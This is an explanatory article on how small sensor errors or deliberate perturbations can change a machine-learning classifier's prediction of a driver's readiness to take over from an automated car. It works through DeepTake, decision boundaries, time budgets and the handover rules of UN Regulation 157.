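# How small changes in sensor inputs alter predictions of a driver's readiness to take over

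## What takeover classifiers predict and what data they use

A takeover classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how a driver would respond if an automated car handed back control. It uses recordings of the driver and the vehicle, such as gaze, heart rate and speed, to classify the expected takeover as, for example, fast or slow. These models are experimental, and most are developed using driving simulators. If a model predicts a slow response, the car could alert the driver earlier or tell them to put their phone away before a problem arises on the road.

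Sensor readings contain errors, and the predicted category depends on those readings. A change to a classifier's input, called a perturbation, may come from noise, a fault or an attacker. If it changes the prediction from a slow takeover to a fast one, the software may give the driver too little time. Judging how small such a change could be requires knowing what the classifier predicts, what data it uses, and where the boundaries between its categories lie.

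### The takeover request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation on six levels, from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Takeover prediction mostly concerns Level 3, conditional automation. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes Level 3 as a system that drives under specific conditions while the human stays ready to step in on request. The driver need not watch the road all the time, which makes Level 3 attractive but also creates the takeover problem. At Level 2, partial automation, the driver has to keep watching. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021), cars at Level 4 and above should handle even a device failure without calling on the driver, though some especially hard cases may still need a human.

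A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. It can be a tone, a message or a vibration. Regulations call it a transition demand and set time limits for it. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request until the driver has resumed control. The start is easy to log, but researchers define the end differently. Some stop timing at the first touch of the wheel or a pedal, others at the press of a button. This choice affects both the published averages and what counts as a slow takeover. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites figures ranging from 0.87 seconds for drivers to brake, through 19.8 seconds to answer a request with a countdown, to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle.

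Takeover quality is how well the driver intervenes after resuming control. Researchers measure it by sideways deviation, the shortest time to collision, emergency braking, or asking the drivers. A fast response does not guarantee a good takeover. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, point out that a driver can take over quickly by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and puts the car behind at risk.

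### DeepTake

DeepTake is a set of neural networks that Pakdamanian and colleagues trained at the University of Virginia to predict takeovers before the request goes out. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and later excluded three whose biometric data had gaps. The simulator used a 30-inch monitor, a gaming wheel and a tablet. While the simulated car followed a rural highway, the participants chatted with the experimenter, used their phones, read articles or solved arithmetic problems. Each participant faced 45 takeover situations, of which 18 were true alarms, 18 were false alarms and nine were hazards without an alarm. When a true alarm sounded, the hazard was about 140 metres, or 13 seconds, ahead. Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel at the same time.

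Eye-tracking glasses supplied the model with gaze position, pupil size and the timing, length and order of fixations (the pauses of the gaze on one spot). A wearable sensor supplied three measures of heart-rate variability and two of skin conductance, which rises when a stressed person sweats. A survey before the drive added gender, workload and stress. The remaining inputs were the driver's side task and the vehicle's distance to the lane edges and to the hazard, steering angle, pedal angles and speed. The model used only the last ten seconds of the drive before the takeover request. Pakdamanian and colleagues also left out the type of alarm, because it would have given the model information about the future.

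These features, 21 in the published list, enter a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. The last layer produces one score per category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. Intention, time and quality each have their own network, with the same hidden-layer structure but different weights.

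| Prediction | Categories | DeepTake's accuracy | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover intention | the driver takes over, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Takeover time | low (under 2.6 s), medium (2.6 to 6.1 s), high (over 6.1 s) | 93% | 73% |
| Takeover quality | low (under 3.5 m sideways, so the car stays in its lane), high (3.5 to 7 m), medium (over 7 and up to 10 m) | 83% | 82% |

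The model's accuracy for takeover time is 20 percentage points higher than its nearest rival's. The earlier takeover studies that Pakdamanian and colleagues list reached between 61% and 79%, though on different tasks. The model's advantage nearly disappears for takeover quality. When the researchers divided takeover time into five categories instead of three, accuracy dropped to 77%, as one would expect if many takeover times are close to the boundaries between categories.

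The 93% figure rests on less independent data than the reported total of about two million observations suggests. That total consists of 2,560 sensor samples from each of 765 takeover situations, and samples a few milliseconds apart are nearly the same. The situations come from 17 people. For cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on another, Pakdamanian and colleagues kept each participant's data in a single part. This is a sensible guard against a model that merely fits one person's habits. They describe their other split, 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, only as random.

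The researchers acknowledge that the simple simulator may have influenced how people behaved, and that they ran everything offline, without data from real roads. They add that the network may rely on a few features that appeared often in these scenarios, so it might do worse in others. They would drop the surveys for use on the road, and would like a future version to predict takeover time in seconds, which would require more data.

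### Other targets and newer predictors

Readiness can also be defined by human ratings instead of a measured takeover. Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, filmed 11 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Californian freeways and asked five raters to score short stretches of the video from 1 to 5 for readiness. Their network estimated the resulting score continuously from gaze, hands, posture and feet, with a mean error of 0.449 points. The data come from real driving instead of a simulator, but the predictions are compared with the opinions of people watching video.

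Takeover classifiers are related to many other driver-state classifiers, which use sensor data to assign a driver to a category of readiness, attention or drowsiness. Rong and colleagues list eyelid and mouth movement as the usual inputs for fatigue, head posture and camera images for distraction, and physiological signals and vehicle data for both. These inputs overlap considerably with DeepTake's, so tests on drowsiness and distraction models are informative about takeover models too, although perturbing a camera image is different from perturbing a table of 21 numbers.

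Studies from 2025 and 2026 have changed the inputs more visibly than they have raised accuracy. Liang and colleagues recorded 466 usable takeovers by 57 drivers, a much broader group than DeepTake's, and trained XGBoost models, which add up many small decision trees. They combined driver characteristics and eye movements with the drivers' own ratings of their situational awareness (how well they understood what was going on around them) and their spare capacity (what they could manage minus what the situation demanded), but used no heart or skin signals. Awareness mattered more for fast reactions, while spare capacity mattered more for takeover quality. Because the drivers gave those ratings after each takeover, a car could not have them at the moment of the request, so the models are better suited to explaining takeovers than to forecasting them.

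Azimi and colleagues measured drivers' brain activity, using near-infrared light directed at the front of the head, along with heart and skin signals. In their experiment, which did not involve a predictor, the kind of hazard affected the takeover more than the side task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while a crash ahead led to faster and steadier ones. In the DeepTake study, the side task had a significant effect on takeover time, but the difference between the studies may partly reflect what each experiment varied. Still, DeepTake's inputs include the distance to the hazard but not its kind, and a classifier that works mainly from sensors on the driver could be missing one of the larger causes of what it predicts.

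*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) still cites DeepTake's accuracy of 83% to 96% as its example of what such models achieve with plenty of suitable data. It contrasts this with a predictor limited to a three-second window, whose F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 64%. It also warns that a trained model may be brittle when a driver reacts unusually or the hazard is new. These percentages cannot be ranked because the outcomes, time windows and drivers differ, but they make it hard to claim that later models are much more accurate than DeepTake.

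### The takeover-time network

The most useful model for studying small input changes is a close relative of DeepTake. Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian analysed it in 2021 for Safe-SCAD, a research project on shared control between driver and car. The network predicts only takeover time, using driving-simulator data from the ten seconds before each takeover request. The researchers recruited 20 participants and excluded three. These numbers match those of the DeepTake study, and Pakdamanian worked on both, so the recordings are very probably the same.

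The takeover-time network is different from the one that scored 93%, though. It takes 25 features, has hidden layers of 21, 18 and 11 units, and sorts takeovers into five categories with about 86% accuracy. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, it has 1,211 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Pakdamanian and colleagues mention in the DeepTake paper that they examined DeepTake's robustness with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Because the two networks differ in design, a proof about the takeover-time network should not be treated as a proof about the other.

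| Category | Takeover-time network | DeepTake, five-category version |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | under 1,612 ms | under 1,500 ms |
| Second | 1,612 to 2,802 ms | 1,500 to 2,600 ms |
| Third | 2,802 to 5,180 ms | 2,600 to 4,700 ms |
| Fourth | 5,180 to 6,370 ms | 4,700 to 6,100 ms |
| Slowest | over 6,370 ms | over 6,100 ms |

The network's category limits are symmetric around 3,991 milliseconds. Their spacing suggests that they were set at half a standard deviation and one standard deviation on either side of an average. If so, they describe the spread of drivers' times and are unrelated to how much time any particular road situation leaves. Takeovers of 2,810 and 5,170 milliseconds share a category, but a takeover of 2,800 milliseconds falls in a different one. A one-category change in a prediction can therefore represent an error of a few milliseconds or of several seconds.

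Before the features reach the network, standard scaling puts them on a common footing:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the raw value, and the mean and standard deviation are those of that feature in the data used for scaling. A scaled value of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Without scaling, a feature could outweigh others merely because its units produce larger numbers. Perturbations to the takeover-time network's inputs use the same scaled units, so a perturbation of 1 changes a feature by one standard deviation.

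When inputs are scaled by their standard deviations, the same change in scaled units can represent different physical changes. Suppose pupil diameter had a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres and speed had one of 5 miles per hour (both figures invented for illustration). A change of 0.1 scaled units would then be 0.05 millimetres in pupil diameter and 0.5 miles per hour in speed. Whether each change is small depends on how well the sensor measures that input. For a yes-or-no input, such as gender in DeepTake's list, a change of 0.1 scaled units may not correspond to any possible real change.

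The 86% may also be inflated. Some takeover categories had far fewer records than others, and a network trained on such data can score well even if it predicts the rare ones poorly. The researchers therefore upsampled the minority categories, repeating records until the categories were balanced. According to the paper, they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same record could be in both.

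If a rare record exists in ten copies and a random four-fifths of all the data is used for training, a copy in the test set has only about a one in two million chance (0.2 to the ninth power) of having no duplicate in the training set. The network would almost certainly be tested on a record it had trained on. If the data was split after the records were copied, the reported accuracy is probably too high, especially for the rare categories. Only repeating the experiment with the split done first would show by how much. The flaw does not invalidate the later measurements of how far an input can move before the prediction changes, because they describe the trained network regardless of its accuracy on new drivers. It does give less reason to trust the original predictions.

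### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

The limits in the table divide takeover times, the outcome being predicted, into categories. A decision boundary is the set of input values at which the classifier's prediction switches from one category to another.

Take an invented classifier with two scaled features. The first, g, is how long the driver looked away from the road during the last ten seconds, and the second, v, is the car's speed. The classifier computes

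s = 0.8g + 0.6v − 1

and predicts a slow takeover if s is above zero and a fast one otherwise. Drawn on a sheet of paper with g along one edge and v along the other, the decision boundary is the straight line where s equals zero. The weights are chosen so that 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which makes the size of s the straight-line distance from the boundary in scaled units.

A driver with g = 1 and v = 0.4 who really would be slow gets a score of 0.04, so the classifier correctly predicts slow. If the eye tracker reports g as 0.94, the score falls to −0.008 and the prediction changes to fast. If one scaled unit of g were two seconds of looking away, that error would be 0.12 seconds. When both readings are off, a smaller error in each is enough to change the prediction. Lowering g and v by 0.03 each gives a score of −0.002, which is also classified as fast.

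The altered input is an adversarial example, meaning that it differs slightly from an input the classifier handles correctly but receives a wrong prediction. Researchers usually find such inputs by deliberate search, but noise can produce the same numbers by accident. The prediction is wrong because only the recording has changed, while the driver looked away for just as long and will still be slow to take over. If the driver had actually looked at the road for another 0.12 seconds, the true takeover time might also have changed a little, and a different prediction would not necessarily be wrong.

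A second driver, with g = 2 and v = 1, has a score of 1.2. The tracker would have to understate this driver's g by more than 1.5 units, or three seconds, to flip the prediction. Yet the two drivers count equally towards accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls. A classifier that gets 93 of 100 test drivers right scores 93% whether those 93 all lie 1.2 units from the boundary or all lie 0.04 units from it.

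A classifier can also be confident in a prediction that a small input error would reverse. Multiplying the whole formula for s by 100 leaves the boundary where it was but raises the first driver's score to 4, which the standard conversion of scores into probabilities turns into 98% confidence in a slow takeover. The same 0.12-second error still reverses the prediction. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained DeepTake with a loss of the general type that rewards a high score for the right category but does not directly reward distance from the boundary.

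Classifiers that use more features tend to be easier to disrupt, because many tiny shifts add up. With 25 features of equal weight, an input 0.04 units from a straight boundary crosses it when every feature shifts by slightly more than 0.008 units in the unfavourable direction. Random noise will rarely shift every feature that way, but someone choosing the shifts can. In a real network of this kind, the boundary consists of many flat pieces joined at angles. It can run close to some drivers' inputs and far from others', and test scores do not reveal these differences.

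A classifier's accuracy doesn't show how far its inputs are from a decision boundary. Pakdamanian and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they wrote that DeepTake's decision boundaries still needed experiments with adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs). Grese and colleagues had to measure these distances separately for the takeover-time network, because its 86% accuracy didn't show them.

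## When a wrong category delays a handover

A predicted takeover category affects the drive only through the controller, the software that uses it to decide when to send the takeover request, which alerts to switch on and whether to slow the car. These decisions set the driver's time budget, the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as a closed lane or a motorway exit. If a wrong category makes the budget shorter than the driver needs, the handover ends too late.

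### How a category becomes a decision

After reviewing 100 articles on takeovers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, proposed giving each driver an individual budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time that the designer chooses in advance to absorb prediction errors and let the driver act without rushing. In this design, the car sends the request when the remaining travel time to a known limit falls to the budget, so a prediction of a fast takeover makes the request come later. If that prediction is wrong, the car can't recover the seconds that passed before the request.

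In a more cautious design, the prediction can add alerts but can't shorten a fixed minimum period. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes such a controller for the Safe-SCAD project. It combines DeepTake's predictions with the car's speed to label the driver attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and responds to the two lower labels with alerts or a lower speed. The underlying automated driving system still handles takeover requests and the minimum-risk manoeuvre.

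If this controller labels a slow driver attentive, it does not prompt the driver to put the phone away. If alerts were already on, the controller switches them off and returns the car to normal speed. The driver still gets the minimum period when the takeover request comes, but may start it less prepared than if the alerts had been on.

Calinescu and colleagues argue that DeepTake's accuracy is sufficient for this purpose because the car can always fall back on a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This argument is reasonable for a controller that only adds alerts, but much weaker for one that sets the timing of takeover requests, because a late request can also use up the road the car needs to stop.

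### A worked example

A hypothetical controller gives each driver the upper bound of their predicted takeover-time category plus a 2-second buffer. The network's fastest category ends at 1.612 seconds, so drivers placed in it get 3.612 seconds to take over. A driver who needs 6.5 seconds belongs in the slowest category. If a perturbation makes the network predict the fastest category instead, that driver takes control 2.888 seconds after the car reaches its limit.

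In that time the car travels about 48 metres at 60 km/h and 104 metres at 130 km/h. These speeds are the original and current maximums for automated lane keeping under UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online history of the regulation. The table shows how other predictions would change the result for the same driver.

| Predicted takeover time | Time budget | Driver who needs 6.5 s | Distance past the limit at 60 km/h | Distance past the limit at 130 km/h |
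|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,612 ms | 3.61 s | 2.89 s late | 48 m | 104 m |
| 1,612 to 2,802 ms | 4.80 s | 1.70 s late | 28 m | 61 m |
| 2,802 to 5,180 ms | 7.18 s | 0.68 s to spare | none | none |
| 5,180 to 6,370 ms | 8.37 s | 1.87 s to spare | none | none |

The slowest category is missing because it has no upper limit for the controller to add 2 seconds to. A designer would have to choose a number, and a low one could give the slowest drivers too little time even when the network classifies them correctly.

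A wrong category makes the handover late only if the driver's real takeover time exceeds the predicted category's upper limit by more than the buffer. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds and is wrongly placed in the fastest category still has 0.9 seconds to spare. A driver who needs 5.1 seconds and is placed in the second category, one away from the right one, is 0.3 seconds late. So the number of changed predictions is a poor guide to the number of late handovers.

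Two seconds is a short buffer compared with those in the literature. In their review, Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that earlier experiments had recommended and got an average buffer of 6 seconds. With that buffer, the misclassified driver would have 7.6 seconds and take control 1.1 seconds before the limit, which is still tight. One experiment in the review compared buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to stay within a preset collision rate.

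### How long drivers take

Whether a driver who needs 6.5 seconds is unusual depends on the drivers and the situation. The review by Liang and colleagues cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The reviewers calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, whose individual means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

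The manufacturers' figures come from real cars, whereas much of the research uses simulators, and the reviewers caution that results from the two can differ substantially. People testing a car for its manufacturer probably expect trouble, but a customer absorbed in a film may not, so customers may need more than about a second to take over.

Drivers also varied widely around the average within each experiment. In a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers without a side task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.17 seconds. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, the drivers had been reading and the situation was less urgent. Younger drivers averaged 3.61 seconds and older drivers 4.33 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.8 seconds for both.

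If the older readers' times followed a bell curve, roughly one in eight would need more than 6.5 seconds. Almost none of Körber's younger drivers in light traffic would. Real takeover times typically have a longer tail on the slow side than a bell curve, so a time budget based on the mean will be far too short for some drivers.

Drivers also tend to take over faster when they have less time. In a 2024 experiment, Wu and colleagues measured average takeover times of 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.98 with 7 seconds, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. Shahini and colleagues found a smaller increase in 2023, from 2.05 seconds with a 5-second budget to 2.60 with a 10-second one. The driver in the worked example might therefore respond somewhat faster than 6.5 seconds after a late request. An average shift of this size would narrow the 2.9-second gap but not close it, and hurried drivers tend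 to overreact.

In the DeepTake experiment, the hazard was about 13 seconds away when the alarm sounded. A network trained on those recordings learns how long drivers take to take control when they have 13 seconds, so a prediction that is correct under those conditions may be wrong if a controller gives them only 4.

DeepTake's button press also shows only that the driver's hands are ready. The review by Liang and colleagues instead measures the takeover up to the first deliberate steering or braking, and cites two studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between situations. Even if the network predicted the right category, a controller that treats a button press as the end of the takeover could start counting the buffer before the driver has understood the road ahead.

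Researchers have mostly tested fixed time budgets, and 7 seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers. In the review's examples, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments differ in speed, the drivers recruited and what counts as a good outcome. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. The reviewers conclude, with good reason, that budgets should adapt to the driver and the situation, but an adaptive budget depends on a prediction that a small input error might change.

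### How a fallback changes the outcome

The worked example assumes that the automation stops controlling the car when it reaches its limit. If the car can instead perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h.

After the wrong prediction, the car travelling at 60 km/h sends its takeover request about 60 metres before the limit. It can wait 1.5 seconds for the driver to respond and still stop in time. At 130 km/h, it sends the request 130 metres before the limit and would pass that point even if its fallback braking started at once.

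A fixed minimum period avoids the problem more directly. If the controller always sends the request at least 10 seconds before the limit, the driver who needs 6.5 seconds takes over with 3.5 seconds to spare, whatever category the network predicts.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines a fixed period with a fallback. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic.

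The timing of the request depends on the reason for it. For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must send the request early enough for a minimum-risk manoeuvre to stop the car before it gets there. The car must send the request as soon as it detects an unforeseen event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation.

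The system keeps driving after the request and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over, it may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

Together, these rules leave a planned handover far more room than the invented controller does. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, so it must send the request at least 524 metres before the event. A driver who needs 6.5 seconds would take control about 289 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, the car must send the request at least 201 metres ahead, and the same driver would have about 93 metres left.

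A manufacturer cannot lawfully use a classifier's prediction to shorten these distances or to delay a request after the car has detected an unforeseen event. It could still use predictions to send planned requests earlier than required or to prepare the driver with alerts. A wrong category would then deprive the driver of this extra help but leave the required minimum in place.

This protection has gaps. The 10-second rule concerns when the minimum-risk manoeuvre starts, and an unexpected obstacle may be less than 10 seconds away. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, whether or not the driver has responded. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane keeping system, the car may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately. In these cases, a driver who was already alert could change the outcome, so a missed alert could matter even in a car that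 follows the regulation.

The United Nations rules also require the car to monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must send a takeover request. The car must also treat the driver as unavailable if it has not detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. It must then warn the driver at once, and send a takeover request if the warning goes on for 15 seconds.

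Requiring two signs protects against some sensor errors. If each sign wrongly indicated an available driver in 5% of cases, and the errors were independent, both would do so in 0.25% of cases. However, one camera may measure both blinking and head movement. Glare or a software fault could then affect both measurements at once, and the rate at which both are wrong could be much closer to 5%.

The time limits also allow a long delay. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the system has confirmed both signs, and the manufacturer uses each interval in full. The car could drive on for 30 seconds before warning the driver and another 15 before asking them to take over. The minimum-risk manoeuvre could start 10 seconds after that at the earliest, 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep and almost 2 kilometres further on at 130 km/h. The car would be driving itself throughout, but with no driver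 ready to take over.

All these figures come from the 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists notices of further amendments up to 19 January 2026. One supplement, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), concerns lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts. The treaty record names 57 parties to the regulation, but not the United States or China, so manufacturers there may work under different fallback rules.

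Regulation 157 is also no longer the only UN route for automated cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a documented argument showing that the risks are acceptable. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rules.

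### Why the two errors have different costs

If the system mistakes a slow driver for a fast one, the driver loses time or a useful warning. The opposite mistake causes an unnecessary alert, an early request or, in a badly designed system, an unnecessary stop. A small cost matrix shows how much this difference can matter. Its invented units need only reflect how bad each outcome is relative to the others.

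| | Car treats the driver as slow | Car treats the driver as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is slow | 0 | 100 |
| Driver is fast | 5 | 0 |

Suppose mistaking a slow driver for a fast one, the more dangerous error, carries a penalty of 100, and the reverse carries a penalty of 5. Two classifiers each get 93 of 100 drivers right. The first mistakes five slow drivers for fast and two fast drivers for slow, for a total penalty of 5 × 100 + 2 × 5 = 510. The second mistakes two slow drivers for fast and five fast drivers for slow, for a total of 2 × 100 + 5 × 5 = 225. The first classifier's penalty is more than twice the second's, even though they are equally accurate.

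The matrix also gives a rule for individual decisions. Let p be the probability that the driver is slow. The expected loss is 100p if the car treats the driver as fast and 5(1 − p) if it treats the driver as slow. The car should therefore prepare for a slow takeover whenever p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. If p is 10%, the driver is probably fast, but the expected loss is 4.5 with preparation and 10 without it. A classifier that picks the more likely category would get this decision wrong.

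The threshold depends on the action. If the car responded to a predicted slow takeover by stopping, and a needless stop carried a loss of 40 units instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 40/140, or about 29%. At a 10% probability of a slow takeover, stopping would have an expected loss of 36 units, compared with 10 for carrying on. It makes sense for a car to sound a chime on weak evidence but stop only on much stronger evidence.

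A needless stop should carry a high penalty because following traffic has to avoid a stationary car. Calinescu and colleagues gave the minimum-risk manoeuvre its own risk value and called for it only as a last resort, since the rules they worked with involved stopping in a motorway lane. The 2023 text allows a car to move to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder, if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Other cars must still stop in their own lane.

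Needless alerts are less harmful, but the harm can grow. Huang and Pitts (2022), cited in the review by Liang and colleagues, warn that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. Someone who has had ten pointless requests may be slower to answer the eleventh. A fixed penalty of 5 units per alert leaves out this effect, and a designer who leaned too far towards caution could make drivers slower to respond.

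Lowering the threshold misclassifies fewer slow drivers, but some drivers will be close to the new threshold, where small input changes can still alter their category. With the threshold at 4.8%, a perturbation that lowers the estimated probability of a slow takeover from 6% to 4% still cancels the alert.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, so the takeover-time network's scores would need correction first. Upsampling its training data tends to make the network overestimate how often the rare categories occur.

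### Level 3 cars and learned predictions

In 2021, Calinescu and colleagues reported that manufacturers were selling cars with Level 2 automation, while regulators were still considering approval for Levels 3 and 4. Automated lane keeping has since reached the market. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page last updated in May 2026, describes it as one of the first commercially available systems to which a driver can safely hand over control.

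To get approval under Regulation 157, a manufacturer has to show that the car can judge whether or not the driver is available, but may choose the method. An approved car therefore may or may not estimate how many seconds the driver would need to take over. The delays calculated above come from an invented controller, not from reconstructions of crashes.

Investigators would need to know what the classifier predicted before the request, and which sensor readings it used, to trace a real crash to a wrong category. Regulation 157 requires a working data recorder and defines its purpose as establishing how the system and the driver interacted, but that definition does not mention predictions of the driver's readiness. If the recorder held only the times of the request and the takeover, investigators could attribute the delay to a slow driver when a wrong prediction had made the request too late.

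## How sensor errors and deliberate changes reach the classifier

Processing usually changes the size of a sensor error before it reaches the classifier. Software removes suspicious readings, fills gaps, smooths the signals, condenses several seconds of data into features and scales those features. Some steps shrink an error, while others enlarge it or spread it across several inputs. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe the full path from sensor to classifier for DeepTake.

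### What the sensors measure

DeepTake's eye-tracking glasses took 60 readings a second, its wearable sensor took 256, and the simulator logged the vehicle data 20 times a second. Pakdamanian and colleagues give no error figures for these sensors, but the sampling rates alone introduce some error. The recorded start of a fixation can be off by up to 17 milliseconds, about a sixth of the length of the shortest fixations in the data. At 55 mph, the highest speed in the data, the car travels 1.2 metres between two simulator readings, so the latest recorded distance to the hazard can be off by that much.

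Errors in the vehicle data would probably be larger on the road than in simulation. The simulation software can calculate the distances to the hazard and the lane edges exactly, but a real car has to estimate them with cameras or radar. Training a network on exact distances does not make it tolerant of errors in them. Steering and pedal angles are easier to measure, but the same type of sensor may read slightly higher in one car than in another.

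The heart sensor shines infrared light into the skin and measures how much comes back. If the sensor shifts, the reflected light changes even when the pulse does not. The researchers put the sensor on each participant's left side because the tablet was on the right, and this kept it fairly still. A driver holding a phone in the left hand would cause more sensor errors than occurred in the experiment.

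Few drivers would wear eye-tracking glasses, so a production car would more likely use a cabin camera. It has to find the eyes from further away, sometimes through spectacles or in the dark. Euro NCAP, an organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars, asks manufacturers for evidence of how well their driver monitors work. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests these figures:

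| What the system should detect | Share of cases detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long glance to the mirrors, with the head turned | 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Long glance to the mirrors or instruments, with only the eyes moving | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for one to two seconds) | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |

These figures suggest that Euro NCAP expects monitors to miss many real events, especially when the head stays still, though they are not pass marks or measurements of particular cars. Camera models score much higher on standard image collections, where accuracy has risen from about 90% to over 99%, according to *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (Dontoh, Ivey and colleagues, 2025). But there the models only have to sort images, not warn a driver in time. Dontoh and colleagues note that one model with 97.2% accuracy still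 needs testing under varied lighting and with parts of the driver hidden.

### From raw readings to model input

Pakdamanian and colleagues first removed outliers, which can catch gross errors but not wrong readings within the normal range. Some gross errors may also have remained, since the published pupil sizes run from 0 to 7, presumably in millimetres, and a pupil cannot measure 0. Unless 0 is just the bottom of the device's scale, the data probably include readings from blinks or lost tracking.

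After discarding any data stream with more than half its values missing, they then filled the remaining gaps with the mean of the available values. Any features still missing after scaling also got the mean, which is 0 in scaled units. A driver whose eyes the tracker can't find therefore looks to the classifier like one with average eye movements. In the invented classifier from earlier, the slow driver with g = 1 and v = 0.4 scored 0.04. If the tracker loses that driver's eyes and the software sets g to 0, the score drops to −0.76 and the prediction changes to fast.

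Gaps may also be most common when the driver is distracted, which is when they matter most. A driver looking down at a phone may hide their eyes from the camera, and the software would then replace the missing values with averages. The reported accuracy leaves out the worst cases because the researchers excluded participants with large gaps in their data, but a car has to work for those drivers too.

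The readings were then smoothed by a method the paper does not specify. If the software replaces each reading with the average of 16 neighbouring ones, independent errors partly cancel and their typical size falls to a quarter (one over the square root of 16). A constant offset remains unchanged. A single spike becomes one-sixteenth as high but affects 16 readings instead of one.

The length of the time window has a similar effect. If a half-second glitch shifts a reading by one scaled unit, it shifts a 2-second average by 0.25 units but a 10-second average by only 0.05. Pakdamanian and colleagues started with windows of 2 and 18 seconds and settled on 10 seconds after experimenting.

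Combining the sensor data required matching it all to the wearable's sampling rate. Vehicle readings arrived far less often, so each had to cover about 13 samples, whether by repetition or interpolation. One wrong steering angle would therefore affect about 13 samples.

Feature extraction can enlarge an error considerably. For the heart signal, the researchers filtered out changes slower than 0.5 cycles a second, such as gradual drift, and faster than 6, such as electrical noise. A hand moving once or twice a second falls between these limits, as does the pulse itself, so the filters let both through. Software then found the heartbeats and calculated three features:

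- SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between beats.
- RMSSD is the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals.
- pNN50 is the share of those differences that exceed 50 milliseconds.

Take a heart that beats exactly every 800 milliseconds, so that all three features are zero. Ten seconds contain about 12 beats, which give 11 intervals and 10 differences. If hand movement makes the software place one beat in the middle 60 milliseconds late, the interval before that beat becomes 860 milliseconds and the one after it 740. Three of the differences change, to 60, −120 and 60 milliseconds, so

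RMSSD = √((60² + 120² + 60²) / 10) ≈ 46 milliseconds

The same misplaced beat raises pNN50 to 30% and SDNN to about 26 milliseconds. Real hearts are less regular, but if the true RMSSD were 30 milliseconds and the error were unrelated to the heart's natural variation, the measured RMSSD would be about 55 milliseconds. This 25-millisecond increase is larger than the 18-millisecond range in the DeepTake data, which runs from 25 to 43. A longer window would reduce the effect of the error, because heart-rate variability is hard to estimate from a dozen beats.

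Skin conductance has a similar weakness. One of its two features is the number of peaks in the window, which ranged from one to six. Even a small movement changes this count by one if it produces a false peak.

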